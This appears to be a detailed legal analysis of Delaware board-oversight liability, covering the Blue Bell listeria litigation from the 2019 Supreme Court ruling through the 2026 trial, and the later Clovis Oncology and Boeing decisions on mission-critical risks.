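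The opinion also leaves unclear whether a purely commercial danger can be mission critical. Early in the opinion, Strine repeated the traditional statement that directors must monitor a company's operational viability, legal compliance and financial performance. On that broad view, a board that never discussed an approaching cash shortage might be as exposed to liability as one that never discussed contamination. The passages about critical and central risks are narrower, because nearly all of them refer to compliance or consumer safety.

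Lawyers also disagreed about how much the ruling had changed. Mondaq's *‘Blue Bell' Reaffirms But Does Not Expand The Boundaries Of Oversight Liability* (2019) describes it as the first in which the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal of a suit based on a failure to monitor, but presents the law as unchanged. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) describes the facts as unusual and the claim as still among the hardest to win. The test is indeed the one Allen and Holland wrote, but a careful Chancery judge had applied it to the same documents and dismissed the case, so Strine's reading made a practical difference. A board could no longer hope to defeat an information-systems claim by pointing only to controls lower down in the company, and needed controls of its own for at least the company's most important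 risks.

Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook, who later took over the case, joked in court that the opinion had "spawned a million CLE panel discussions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Bid to Exit Outbreak Claims Baffles Delaware Judge* (2025). CLE is continuing legal education, the courses lawyers take to keep their licences.

### What the court did not decide

The court did not find anyone liable or decide that a better system would have prevented the deaths. Strine said only that the deficiencies the FDA found in 2015 "might have been rectified" if managers had been required to report to the board.

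He also left the design of the system to directors, who have wide discretion to suit it to their industry and resources. Although the lack of a committee is first on his list, he never said that a board must have one. The six items on the list describe what one board failed to do and should not be read as requirements. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill: Addressing and Monitoring Corporate Risk*, likewise advised that either a committee or a regular place on the board's agenda could help to show that directors were monitoring a risk. Goodwin doubted that a standing committee would suit every company, because of the administrative work it creates.

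A court must not judge whether the system was effective, but the directors must have tried to set up a "reasonable" one, and it is hard to assess that without looking at the system's quality. A board that asked its chief executive once every five years whether the food was safe, and recorded his answer, would literally have a system. A judge would probably treat it as a pretence, but Strine did not explain how to tell a pretence from a poor system. He did not have to, because he found no sign that Blue Bell's board had any system for food safety.

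The courts left two other questions unanswered. Marchand's shares were in a holding company, which owned about 70 per cent of the ice-cream partnership and all of the company that managed the partnership. Slights asked the parties for extra briefs on whether a holding company's directors must oversee a business that another company runs under contract, but he dismissed the case without deciding the question. Strine simply approved of treating the whole enterprise as one. Neither judge settled what duty officers such as Kruse and Bridges owe when they fail to supervise. Marchand argued that carelessness was enough for his claim against the two managers, and the defendants replied that he had to show bad faith.

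### Fifteen votes

Both of Marchand's claims depended on demand futility, which meant showing that it would have been futile to ask the board to sue. This was comparatively simple for the oversight claim, because ten of the eleven directors were defendants and a strong enough claim would itself disqualify them from deciding whether to sue. For the claim against Kruse and Bridges, the court also examined the other directors' personal ties to the Kruse family.

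The board had fifteen votes, with Reimann holding five and each of the other directors holding one. Marchand needed to raise a reasonable doubt about directors who together held at least eight. The table shows how the two courts counted the votes.

| Director | Votes | Connection to the Kruse family | Impartial enough to decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Kruse | 1 | He was a defendant to the claim | No |
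| Greg Bridges, Howard Kruse, Jim Kruse | 3 | Relatives of Paul Kruse; Bridges was also a defendant to the claim | No, as the defendants conceded |
| Richard Dickson, John Barnhill | 2 | Both had spent their careers at Blue Bell | No |
| Dorothy MacInerney | 1 | She had written a history of Blue Bell and a biography of Ed Kruse, Paul's father | No, though Slights found it close |
| W.J. Rankin | 1 | He was the retired chief financial officer, whose career the family had made | Yes in 2018, no in 2019 |
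| Paul Ehlert | 1 | The two families were old friends, and his uncle had been a pallbearer at a Kruse funeral in 1951 | Yes in 2018; not decided in 2019 |
| Patricia Ryan | 1 | She had urged Ed Kruse to write his memoirs | Yes, as Marchand conceded |
| Bill Reimann | 5 | None alleged; he represented Moo Partners | Yes, as Marchand conceded |

Slights counted seven votes for Marchand, one too few. Seven would have been a majority if each of the eleven directors had held one vote. The five votes that Blue Bell gave Moo Partners in return for rescuing it from the outbreak nearly ended Marchand's claim over that outbreak. Extra votes can also help a plaintiff if the director who holds them has a conflict. Zeberkiewicz and Greco suggested that companies with such arrangements consider returning to one vote per director when the board decides whether to sue, in case this happens.

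The appeal depended on whether Rankin was independent of the Kruse family. Ed Kruse had hired him as an administrative assistant in 1981 and promoted him to chief financial officer five years later. Rankin joined the board in 2004 and retired from his job in 2014. Marchand also alleged that the family had led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 for a local college, which named an agricultural building after Rankin. Slights thought this allegation too vague because Marchand had not said who gave how much. He gave more weight to Rankin's vote in February 2016 against giving Paul Kruse back both of his titles. Slights reasoned that a director who had opposed Kruse on something so important to him was not under his control.

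Strine thought this was the wrong comparison, because voting against a friend on a question of governance is much easier than voting to sue him. As a Chancery judge in 2003, he had written in a case about the software company Oracle that refusing a colleague something he wants must generally be less difficult than finding that he has committed serious wrongdoing and should be sued, and he now quoted that opinion. The Supreme Court had recently taken a similar view of friendship in two other cases. In one the directors had been close friends for half a century, and in the other they owned an aeroplane together. Occasional dinners would still not be enough to rule out a director, but Rankin owed the family his first job at the company, his promotions and the building named after him. Slights had also ruled out Dickson and Barnhill because of careers much like Rankin's, so the 2016 vote was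 the main thing that set Rankin apart.

That vote was also weak evidence of independence because the proposal to divide Kruse's titles came from Reimann, Rankin's brother-in-law, though Strine did not use this point. One could object, though, that Rankin owed the most to Ed Kruse, who had died in 2015, and the suit was against Ed's son. Strine treated loyalty to the family as loyalty to its members. That inference is reasonable at the pleading stage, but Rankin's own testimony might contradict it.

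Counting Rankin, Marchand had the eight directors he needed, so the court did not have to consider Ehlert. It might not have had to consider Rankin either. Slights had acknowledged in a footnote that if most of the board faced liability on the oversight claim, the board might also be unable to decide about the claim against the managers, since both claims rested on the same events.

### How much silent minutes can prove

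Much of the ruling depends on what the minutes leave out. Minutes are summaries, and a company secretary may write "plant operations were discussed briefly" after a long and worried conversation. Several of Blue Bell's directors also knew the business from the inside. Kruse and Bridges ran it, Dickson had once managed the Oklahoma plant, and Howard Kruse was a former chief executive. They could easily have talked about sanitation without anyone writing it down.

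According to Slights, the minutes Marchand obtained began in January 2014, after seven of the eight unfavourable inspections on his list had taken place. So when Strine wrote that the board had not received official notices of food-safety deficiencies "for several years", he was partly assuming that earlier meetings had been like the later ones. That assumption may well be right, but the documents did not establish it.

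The main reply is that Marchand did not yet have to prove anything. At the pleading stage, when silence in the records has two plausible explanations, the court accepts the plaintiff's. A stricter rule would be nearly impossible to satisfy, because a stockholder who has only documents cannot show that an unrecorded conversation did not happen.

The minutes omit the repeated positive tests for listeria but record new equipment, an oven, training grants, a good report from an environmental regulator and successful audits. A secretary who noted a successful audit would probably have noted the listeria tests too, if anyone had mentioned them. The omission would be much weaker evidence if the minutes had left out nearly everything.

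The directors also had a chance to show that the board had monitored safety. Dudderar and colleagues recount that at a hearing in March 2018, Slights asked whether a board-level reporting system existed, and the defendants offered to send him more minutes. Nine days later they submitted minutes from April 2014 to February 2015. Strine's quotations from the April and September meetings came from that set, so the directors had supplied some of the best evidence against themselves. Their opportunity was limited, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss looks mainly at the complaint and the documents it relies on, and hears no witnesses. Still, if the board had adopted a safety policy or a reporting schedule, this was an obvious time to produce it.

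Zeberkiewicz and Greco, whose firm represented Kruse and Bridges, advised boards to write fuller minutes. They recommended recording that directors had received reports on the company's main risks and what they did in response, and keeping the presentations as evidence. They cited Citigroup as a model because the minutes of a 2012 meeting listed the work under way to fix the bank's money-laundering controls, including a programme in Mexico. A judge dismissed the suit against Citigroup's directors in 2017. The advice is sound, but it also helps boards that treat oversight as a formality, and a judge who has read only the minutes may not be able to distinguish them from attentive ones. At Blue Bell, the people who could say what the directors had discussed did not testify until 2026.

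## The case after 2019: a special committee, a trial and its result

Those witnesses testified before Vice Chancellor Cook in February and March 2026, more than six years after the Supreme Court sent the case back to Chancery. He had not ruled as of 11 August 2026, according to KWHI's *Judge Challenges Blue Bell's Defense in Shareholder Lawsuit* (2026). Much of the delay came from a committee of Blue Bell directors, who spent four years investigating the claims before deciding to pursue them.

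### The special litigation committee

Once a court accepts that a board cannot decide impartially whether to sue, the stockholder controls the company's claim. The board can take it back only by appointing directors who had no part in the events to a *special litigation committee* and giving them its full power over the lawsuit. The committee investigates and decides what would be best for the company. It may negotiate a settlement, take over the claims, let the stockholder carry on or ask the judge to dismiss the suit.

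The Delaware Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1981, in *Zapata v. Maldonado*. It reasoned that a conflicted board can still delegate its power to members who have no conflict, but that these members may go easy on their colleagues. So a committee that wants a suit dismissed must prove that it was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably, and the judge may still refuse to dismiss the suit if it does.

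Blue Bell's board formed a special committee on 7 August 2019, seven weeks after the Supreme Court's ruling. Its members were Joseph Cialone, Ralph McBride and Charles Elson, a University of Delaware law professor. None of them was a defendant. In September the parties told the court that they had agreed to pause the suit, but no judge ever entered an order pausing it. Jack Marchand died in 2022 and his estate took his place. Slights retired, and the case passed to Cook.

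In a derivative suit the company is formally a defendant, because it has not chosen to sue. In September 2023 the committee asked Cook to make Blue Bell the plaintiff instead, using Marchand's existing complaint, and he agreed six days later. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting the Special Litigation Committee's Motion* (2024) mentions the committee's investigation but does not include its findings or its reasons for backing the claims.

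The choice is still some evidence in the estate's favour, because three directors with access to the company's files could have asked for a dismissal and instead decided to sue their colleagues and predecessors. Frank Favia, a partner at the law firm Mayer Brown, said in Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) that this strengthened the plaintiff's position. But the committee had to decide only whether suing was good for Blue Bell, and a claim that would probably fail at trial can still be worth bringing for the settlement it may produce.

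The committee tried to settle the claims through mediation, but failed. It then concluded that the company would do better to return them to the estate, whose administrator is Roseann Marchand. Cook approved the change on 18 April 2024. The committee gave no fuller explanation in the order, but one practical advantage is that Blue Bell would not have to pay for a trial against its own directors, since stockholders' lawyers in these suits usually work for a share of what they recover.

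The defendants objected that the order's wording could cause confusion about the committee's role. Cook called their concerns "vague and theoretical". He added that they were the committee's opponents in the case, and that many of them had signed the board consent they now wanted to read narrowly. The committee kept its authority to act for Blue Bell in the suit, so it could still have made a deal later. The company's position at trial was peculiar because its committee had endorsed the claims, yet Bloomberg Law reported that the company contended the plaintiff could not prove them.

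### The partners' suit and the $60 million settlement

The $60 million settlement often mentioned in accounts of the Blue Bell litigation ended a different case, *Wenske v. Blue Bell Creameries*. Mary Giddings Wenske sued in October 2017, two months after Marchand. She and her fellow plaintiff were limited partners in the ice-cream business, investors who share in the profits but do not manage the partnership. They accused the directors of ignoring years of reports about "unsanitary practices and conditions", according to Insurance Journal (2018). Marchand made much the same accusation, but on behalf of a different company and under different rules.

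| | *Marchand* | *Wenske* |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | A stockholder in the holding company | Two limited partners in the ice-cream partnership |
| Whose claim it was | The holding company's | The partnership's |
| Basis of the claim | Directors' and officers' fiduciary duties | Promises in the partnership agreement |
| Position of the holding company | It would receive any damages | It was a defendant and paid for the settlement |
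| Special committee | It took over the claims in 2023 | Slights refused to pause the suit for it |
| Outcome | Undecided as of 11 August 2026 | Settled for $60 million in 2020 |

The two suits also differed over committees. The partnership's general partner, the company that managed it, had formed its own committee and asked for time to investigate. Slights refused in August 2019, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Wenske v. Blue Bell Creameries, Inc.* As Potter Anderson's *Wenske v. Blue Bell Creameries, Inc.* explains, the committee got its authority from the general partner, which had a disabling conflict, so the committee had the same conflict. The general partner was still the one accused, even with new people appointed to act for it. In a corporation, the conflict lies with particular directors, and others can act without them.

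Wenske's side also tried to minimise Marchand's suit, telling Slights in 2019 that it was merely "an indemnification case" because the holding company could recover from its directors only what it had to pay as a result of *Wenske*. Slights thought this was a reason to try *Wenske* first. The parties settled through a mediator that December, and Slights approved the settlement on 13 July 2020.

The holding company paid $15 million in cash, cancelled $45 million of debt and received no money. So the company on whose behalf Marchand was suing bore the cost of the partners' settlement, and under the partners' own theory, the estate could now try to recover that cost from the directors.

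### The release that nobody noticed

The defendants said they first realised in January 2025 that the *Wenske* settlement might also have ended Marchand's suit. They asked Cook for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based on the written claims and defences without a trial.

The settlement of the partners' suit released claims over the outbreak that "any" limited partner could have brought in that suit. The holding company was a limited partner because it owned more than 69 per cent of the partnership's units. The defendants argued that the company had therefore given up its claims against its own directors, though they essentially conceded that nobody had intended or understood this at the time.

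In his opinion of 10 December 2025, Cook accepted that they had a compelling textual argument. The words "any limited partner" naturally include the largest one. The settlement also preserved certain reimbursement rights for the individual directors but not for the holding company, which suggested that the holding company was among those giving up claims. Cook still let the suit continue.

One problem with the settlement was that the directors who agreed to it may have had no power to give up the Marchand claims. When the holding company signed, its special committee already had sole control of those claims, and the committee had taken no part in the negotiations.

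Chancery rules require a judge to approve the settlement of a derivative claim as fair to the company. Slights was presiding over both cases, but no one told him that approving one settlement would end the other suit, and the holding company's stockholders received no notice. Cook doubted that Slights would have approved a bargain in which the holding company paid $60 million and gave up its claims against the directors to escape a claim that was difficult to prove.

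Cook also considered *acquiescence*, a rule that can stop someone from relying on a right if they knowingly stayed silent while others acted as though the right did not exist. The defendants had said nothing about the release for more than five years, while the committee investigated and the estate prepared for trial. He found it hard to believe that their sophisticated lawyers had not known about a complete defence. He wrote that their argument had a "kaleidoscopic feel", as though they had only just seen the release in a new way.

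Cook held that it was "reasonably conceivable" that the release did not bar the claims, which was enough to deny the motion. He left open what the defendants had known, and deferred their argument that an award to the estate would compensate the same loss twice. The ruling was narrower than Bloomberg Law reported when it said he had found that the settlement had no effect on Marchand's case.

Even if the defence had succeeded, the directors could have faced further claims. The day before the hearing in October 2025, the estate asked to add three, arguing that if the release was valid, the directors who approved the settlement had breached their duties by giving away the company's claims.

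### Why the case did not settle

Defendants who fail to get an oversight claim dismissed usually settle. Claims against Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders of Meta over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal reached trial in July 2025, but the parties settled on the second day, according to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court* (2026). The settlement was worth $190 million.

Insurers often pay for such settlements under directors' and officers' (D&O) policies. This insurance matters particularly in derivative suits. Delaware law lets a company cover its directors' legal expenses, but generally not the damages they owe to the company itself, since the company would be paying itself. Without insurance, directors have to pay those damages themselves.

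Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) gives the "skimpy insurance" of Blue Bell's leaders as a reason they went to trial. Directors who would have to pay a settlement themselves have more reason to risk a trial, especially on a claim that plaintiffs seldom win. The estate had a reason to settle, because it might struggle to collect a large judgment from ten individuals, but no one was offering it money. The case may have reached trial partly because Blue Bell had bought so little insurance, so the fact that it was tried does not show that its facts were stronger than those of the cases that settled.

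### Charges and defences at the trial

The trial opened on 24 February 2026. Cook heard testimony from the company's leaders that week, and the trial resumed on 25 March, with expert witnesses expected, according to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court* (2026) for the week of 25 March. It was the first completed trial of an oversight claim in the Court of Chancery.

The estate accused the directors of failing to set up a system to oversee food safety and regulatory compliance. It accused the officers of failing to run the plants safely and of disregarding the risk of contamination. Its lawyers argued that managers had too much freedom to decide what to tell the board, and did not tell it about the risks that led to the outbreak. Strine had made much the same objection in 2019.

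In a 2023 case about McDonald's, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers also have a duty of oversight, and that a plaintiff must prove bad faith to show that they breached it. But Kruse and Bridges also ran the business, and the estate's claim covered what they did as well as what they failed to supervise. Delaware's exculpation statute does not protect officers in suits brought on the company's behalf, so they might be liable for gross negligence in their own decisions. The outside directors could be liable only if they had acted in bad faith.

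Kruse testified that the company held staff and production meetings twice a week, that the board kept detailed minutes of its monthly meetings, and that managers could walk through his "open door" to discuss concerns, according to Bloomberg Law. KWHI reported that other current and former officials said the board had met unusually often and that key facts about food safety had been available before anyone knew of an outbreak.

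This testimony helps the directors in one respect. Someone who met the managers every month and knew that they reviewed the inspection reports might honestly have believed that this was adequate oversight, and an honest but mistaken belief is not bad faith.

It is weaker as evidence of a board-level system. The staff meetings were for managers, and the open door was the chief executive's. Information can be "available" at a company without anyone having to give it to the directors. Kruse's praise for the minutes could also hurt the defendants. If the minutes were detailed, it is harder to explain why those from 2014 do not mention the positive listeria swabs, and harder to argue that the secretary left out an important discussion.

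### The Army's complaints and the 2011 tests

The most damaging reported testimony came from Andy Kollman, who was Blue Bell's quality control manager during the outbreak and its vice-president of operations by the trial. After the US Army, an important customer, complained about high coliform levels in samples of Blue Bell's products, Kollman began testing finished products for pathogens. In 2011 the company found potential listeria in ice cream. Kollman testified, according to Bloomberg Law, that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and distributed the products for sale.

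If Cook believes Kollman, Kruse, who was chief executive in 2011, not only missed a warning but ended the tests that could have shown how serious it was. The evidence also makes the positive swabs of 2013 and 2014 look worse. They came from surfaces that did not touch food, so a manager might have thought they had little to do with the product, but someone who already knew about a possible positive in the ice cream itself had less excuse for thinking so.

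"Potential" listeria may have meant a preliminary result that covered harmless species, as the later results from Oklahoma did. The reported testimony also concerns what Kruse did, and does not establish what the other directors knew. They could use it in their own defence by arguing that the chief executive did not tell them about the results. The estate would answer that a rule requiring managers to report such results might have stopped him from withholding them, or at least shown that the directors had tried to stay informed.

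Kollman's account is also relevant to the kind of claim the estate could bring. On appeal in 2019, the defendants' lawyers said Marchand was no longer pursuing a red-flags claim. But according to reports of the trial, the accusation covered both a failure to monitor and a failure to act on red flags. The Army's complaints are a plausible red flag for anyone who knew about them.

Cook seemed to regard them as important. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Executive Grilled on US Army's Sanitation Concerns* (2026) reports that on the second day he pressed the company's leaders on what they knew about the risk of a dangerous pathogen in the plants, when they knew it and what they did. A judge would need to answer these questions to decide whether someone had consciously ignored a danger.

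In August, Cook was still concerned about the link between coliforms and pathogens. KWHI quotes him as saying, "That's extraordinary tension in the evidence." A high coliform count does not show that listeria is present, so the defendants can say that the Army's complaints were not a listeria warning. But Kollman had started testing for pathogens because of a coliform complaint, which suggests that the company's own quality manager thought coliforms might indicate pathogens. If Cook agrees, the high coliform counts at the Oklahoma plant in April 2014 would count as another warning.

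### Bad faith, causation and damages

At the pleading stage, the Supreme Court could infer bad faith from what the board's minutes left out. At trial, the estate had to prove that its account was more likely true than not. The standard for liability had not softened. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* reports that in a 2026 ruling on Boeing, the Court of Chancery again required that directors "know that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations".

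Cook has to apply that test to each defendant. Kruse and Bridges ran the company and would have known most about the plants. Dorothy MacInerney, by contrast, was a historian who had written about Blue Bell and the Kruse family. To hold her liable on the information-systems claim, Cook would have to find that she knew the board was making no real effort to monitor food safety and accepted it. She must have known that safe ice cream mattered, but she may have assumed that the people who had made it all their lives were taking care of safety. Unlike Strine, Cook could hear directors explain such assumptions in person.

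The estate must also show that a breach caused a loss. Open Casebook cites a 2018 Chancery ruling that compares a fiduciary claim to an ordinary tort, in which the plaintiff has to prove a duty, a breach, an injury and that the breach caused the injury. Here, the estate has to show that if the board had required reports, managers would have passed on the bad results, the directors would have demanded action, and that action would have found the contamination before it did most of its damage.

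Causation is harder to prove because responding to the Oklahoma swabs alone would not have removed the listeria in Texas that reached the Kansas hospital. But testing finished products across the company might have caught both problems. Kollman's testimony is therefore important for causation as well as bad faith, because he described the company giving up this kind of test, which was the most likely to have worked.

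The estate estimates that the outbreak cost Blue Bell $346 million, according to KWHI. *Delaware Chancery Court Approves Motion Permitting CSKD to Proceed*, by the estate's law firm, Chimicles Schwartz Kriner & Donaldson-Smith, explains that the claims cover the shutdown and the dilution of the stockholders' shares. Even if Cook finds a breach, he need not accept the whole figure. The ice-cream partnership ran the plants, and the holding company owned only about 69 per cent of it, so some of the loss belonged to other investors. Those investors have already received a settlement, and the defendants therefore argue that a further award could pay for the same harm twice. Some losses would also have occurred under a perfect reporting system, because the company would still have had to stop production and clean its plants once it found listeria.

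### Predictions and possible outcomes

Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), published the week after the trial ended, predicted that the directors would very probably win, but noted that their testimony had "raised the court's eyebrows" about whether Blue Bell had a system for reporting and monitoring red flags. Both observations can be right, since Cook might find that the board had no adequate system but that no director acted in bad faith.

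Before the trial, Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, told Bloomberg Law that a finding of liability would probably reflect "a storm-of-the-century scenario". She thought the court could use such a case to explain what the law requires while making liability so hard to establish that the duty had little force. Delaware has a reason to reassure directors, because some prominent companies have left for Texas or Nevada. Texas law presumes that directors act in good faith. Favia thought a ruling friendly to boards could help Delaware compete with those states, while one friendly to stockholders could make it harder to compete.

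The directors could win on different grounds. If Cook held that monthly meetings and an open door amounted to a reporting system, other boards could rely on similar habits, and the 2019 ruling would lose much of its practical effect. If he held that the board had no system but did not realise it was neglecting its duty, directors would still be expected to have one, but stockholders would find it very hard to hold them liable for lacking it. If the directors won only on causation, findings of bad faith could still stand. Whichever side loses can appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court.

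## Clovis Oncology and Boeing: drug trials and aircraft safety as mission-critical risks

While the Blue Bell suit awaited trial, judges in the Court of Chancery began applying the 2019 ruling to other companies. The first was Slights, whose dismissal of Marchand's suit the Supreme Court had just reversed. On 1 October 2019, less than four months after the reversal, he allowed stockholders to sue the directors of Clovis Oncology, a developer of cancer drugs. According to *Observations on Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Walsh and Mozal, 2019), it was the first oversight claim to get past the pleading stage since *Marchand*. The stockholders complained mainly of a collapse in the share price, and Slights had to decide what "mission critical" meant at a company that had never sold anything.

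### A response that needed a second scan

Slights (2019), in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation*, took his facts from the complaint and from about 3,000 pages of company records that the stockholders had obtained through books-and-records demands. Clovis had no sales revenue and three drugs in development. The most promising was rociletinib, or Roci, for a type of lung cancer that no approved targeted drug then treated. Clovis estimated the market for such drugs at $3 billion a year, and it was racing to win FDA approval before AstraZeneca's rival drug, Tagrisso.

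Before a clinical trial starts, the company and the FDA agree on a protocol, which sets out how the company will run the trial, analyse the data and measure success. For the Roci trial, Clovis adopted RECIST, the most widely used set of rules for judging whether a tumour has responded to treatment. The main measure was the objective response rate, the percentage of patients whose tumours shrink meaningfully. According to the stockholders, RECIST treats shrinkage on one scan as an unconfirmed response, which counts towards the rate only if a later scan also shows it.

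Suppose 100 patients take a drug, 60 have smaller tumours at the first scan, and only 30 of those 60 still have smaller tumours at the second. The confirmed response rate is 30 per cent. A company that reports 60 per cent is counting 30 patients whose improvement did not last, or whose first scan was misleading.

Roci's figures were close to these. Clovis told investors for more than a year that the response rate was about 60 per cent under RECIST. In October 2015, when the FDA asked for more data, the company gave it a confirmed rate of between 28 and 34 per cent. According to Clovis's later settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the confirmed rate was only 40 per cent when the company first presented the higher figure at a medical conference in May 2014.

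### The slides

The stockholders could show what the directors had in front of them because managers put the response rate in presentation after presentation.

| Date | What the board saw | What Clovis told others |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | 58 per cent, which managers said would improve as patients had second and third scans | 58 per cent, in investor calls and an August press release |
| Around September 2014 | 63 per cent, compared with a confirmed 70 per cent for Tagrisso; another presentation marked Roci's rate "Unconfirmed" | Roci and Tagrisso had similar response rates |
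| November and December 2014 | A forecast that by mid-March the rate would be below 60 per cent and might be below 50 | 67 per cent, in a press release |
| April 2015 | 53.3 per cent in the best group of patients and as little as 37.1 per cent in others | 59 per cent, the next day, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* |
| October and November 2015 | 46 per cent, labelled as a mixture of unconfirmed and confirmed responses | 60 per cent, in a press release and earnings call |

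Managers also told the board in 2014 that about 80 per cent of unconfirmed responses were later confirmed, a hopeful estimate that still left about a fifth unconfirmed.

Meanwhile, Clovis used the higher figure to raise money. It sold $287 million of notes in September 2014 and more than $316 million of shares in July 2015. Every director signed the share prospectus, which gave the rate as 60 per cent. On 16 November 2015 Clovis published the confirmed rate. Its share price fell by 70 per cent, reducing its market value by more than $1 billion, and the following May it withdrew its application to sell Roci. The company paid a $20 million penalty to the SEC and settled one investor suit for $142 million in cash and stock.

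### Why only the red-flags claim survived

The stockholders brought both kinds of oversight claim, but their information-systems claim failed because of facts they had pleaded themselves. Clovis's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee was specifically responsible for overseeing compliance with FDA requirements, and the full board reviewed detailed information about the trial at every meeting. Slights found it "difficult to conceive" how anyone could prove that such a board had no reporting system. Blue Bell's directors could cite no comparable committee or regular board discussion of food safety.

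The same facts helped the red-flags claim, because a board that studied the trial at every meeting could not easily claim to have missed the results. Slights inferred from the complaint that the directors knew the trial followed RECIST, and that RECIST, industry practice and FDA guidance all required confirmed responses. He also inferred that managers were publishing unconfirmed responses to keep up with Tagrisso, and that the directors knew this from their slides and did nothing.

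The directors disputed nearly every step of this argument. They said the distinction between confirmed and unconfirmed responses was highly technical and that nobody had shown they understood it. Slights answered that the board consisted of experts, including a cancer researcher at Harvard and several veterans of health-care investing, and that the company had relied on the response rate to raise capital. The directors also argued that the FDA accepted unconfirmed responses as interim results because Roci was on an accelerated approval track. They pointed to an October 2015 board report in which managers, describing the FDA's review, said they would cite an unconfirmed rate of about 46 per cent. Slights thought the report could mean either that the FDA had no objection or that it had not noticed. At the pleading stage he had to adopt the reading that favoured the stockholders.

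Some of the evidence favours the directors. The stockholders had also accused three of them of selling shares before the bad news came out, and Slights dismissed that claim because each had kept at least 96 per cent of his holding. Slights wrote that they "rode over the falls" with everyone else. Directors who knew that Roci was failing had a strong reason to sell, so their losses suggest that they still believed in the drug. But they could have believed in it while knowing that the published rate was wrong, and may have hoped that later scans would raise the true rate to match. Slights did not discuss the shareholdings when he considered the oversight claim, though a judge hearing the directors testify would have had to.

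He openly doubted causation. He wrote in a footnote that Roci may not have worked, in which case the board could not have changed that. With honest reporting, the share price would have fallen sooner, and perhaps from a lower peak. The penalty and the investor settlement are easier to blame on the directors, since both arose from what Clovis had told people about the drug.

### "More rigorously exercised"

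Slights went beyond the labelled slides and drew a general rule from *Marchand*. When outside regulations govern a company's "mission critical" operations, he wrote, the board's oversight "must be more rigorously exercised."

He presented this as something *Marchand* "makes clear", but the wording is his own. The passages he cited are Strine's single "mission critical" sentence and the descriptions of food safety as a central compliance issue. Strine used them to explain why Blue Bell's board needed some system of its own, and did not say that directors must watch certain risks more closely than others. Later readers have missed this. Mondaq's *Boeing decision suggests importance of board oversight over critical risks and operations* attributes the wording to the Delaware Supreme Court.

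The rule applies only if the operation is critical and outside regulations govern it. Slights explained the second condition by distinguishing business risk from compliance with positive law. Directors may risk the company on a drug that turns out not to work, but they may not let the company break the law. So although Slights called Roci the company's mission-critical product, the oversight failure he identified concerned the trial protocol and the FDA rules behind it.

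That stretches "positive law" a little. RECIST is a scientific standard, and Clovis could have chosen another. It became binding because Clovis wrote it into a protocol agreed with the FDA, and according to the complaint, the FDA will not approve a drug if the company departs from its protocol. On this reasoning, directors can be required to oversee compliance with a standard their company adopted voluntarily, at least once a regulator's decision depends on it.

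Slights also applied the idea of mission-critical risk to the red-flags claim, which Marchand had not pursued on appeal. Delaware judges had long said that a red flag counts only if someone waves it in the directors' faces or if a "careful observer" would see it. Slights added that a careful observer is one whose gaze is fixed on the company's mission-critical regulatory issues. Such a person might miss the word "Unconfirmed" on a slide about a minor product, but should not miss it on a slide about the drug trial that would decide whether Clovis ever had a product. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2019), in *In re Clovis*, pointed out that a plaintiff must still show red flags of non-compliance, however important the subject.

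### Boeing's audit committee

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing's board had more formal oversight of risk than Blue Bell's. From 2011 until August 2019, it had five standing committees, including an Audit Committee responsible for risk and compliance. That committee discussed the company's risk policies with managers, heard from the compliance chief at least once a year, and reported regularly to the full board.

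Morgan Zurn (2021), then a vice chancellor, nevertheless held in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* that the stockholders had adequately pleaded a complete failure to set up a reporting system for aircraft safety. She examined the subjects the Audit Committee had actually taken up, not just its general remit. No committee's charter mentioned aircraft safety. The Audit Committee's yearly compliance updates did not address it, and neither did the board's discussions of audit plans in 2014 and 2017. The committee concentrated on financial risks. From the development of the 737 MAX until regulators grounded it, the committee never mentioned "safety" in connection with the aircraft or asked for a presentation on it.

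John Briggs, a former director, had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. Zurn treated this as the board's own recognition of the gap. That inference goes a little beyond the evidence, since Briggs retired in 2011, seven years before the first crash, but the committee structure he described remained in place until after the second.

The stockholders alleged that Boeing had no formal system for monitoring safety and that safety problems did not regularly reach the board. Managers did speak to the board about safety from time to time, but MoFo's *Director Oversight of AI Requires Strong Processes and Good-Faith Engagement* concludes from the ruling that such ad hoc updates may be insufficient where a risk is mission critical. As with Blue Bell's discussions of "operations", directors who rely on occasional updates cannot tell whether a quarter with no reported problems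 was safe.

A general compliance committee was enough at Clovis, but a general risk committee was not enough at Boeing, because of the difference in what reached the directors. Clovis's committee was expressly responsible for FDA compliance, and the whole board reviewed the trial results at every meeting. Boeing's committee had a remit broad enough to ask about aircraft safety, but on the pleaded facts it did not.

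Slights had stressed regulation and the company's survival in describing mission-critical risks, while Zurn, in the passages Mondaq quotes, stressed the people a product can hurt. She included the safety of products that are "widely distributed and used by consumers", and contrasted Boeing with companies whose products could not cause "material suffering, even short of death". Blue Bell fitted both descriptions. Clovis fits Slights's much better than Zurn's, because the failure Slights relied on was the misreported response rate, which the stockholders blamed for financial and reputational harm. Zurn treated aircraft safety as mission-critical even though Boeing was not a monoline company. Commercial aircraft brought in about 62 per cent of its revenue in 2017, and defence and other work made up most of the rest.

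The stockholders' red-flags claim against the directors also survived. The directors asked for changes to the opinion in their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, stressing that Zurn had ruled on a partial record and that they were confident about what the full record would show. The court never reviewed a full record because the parties agreed to settle two months after the ruling. The settlement called for a $237.5 million payment to Boeing and changes to its board. Zurn approved it in March 2022.

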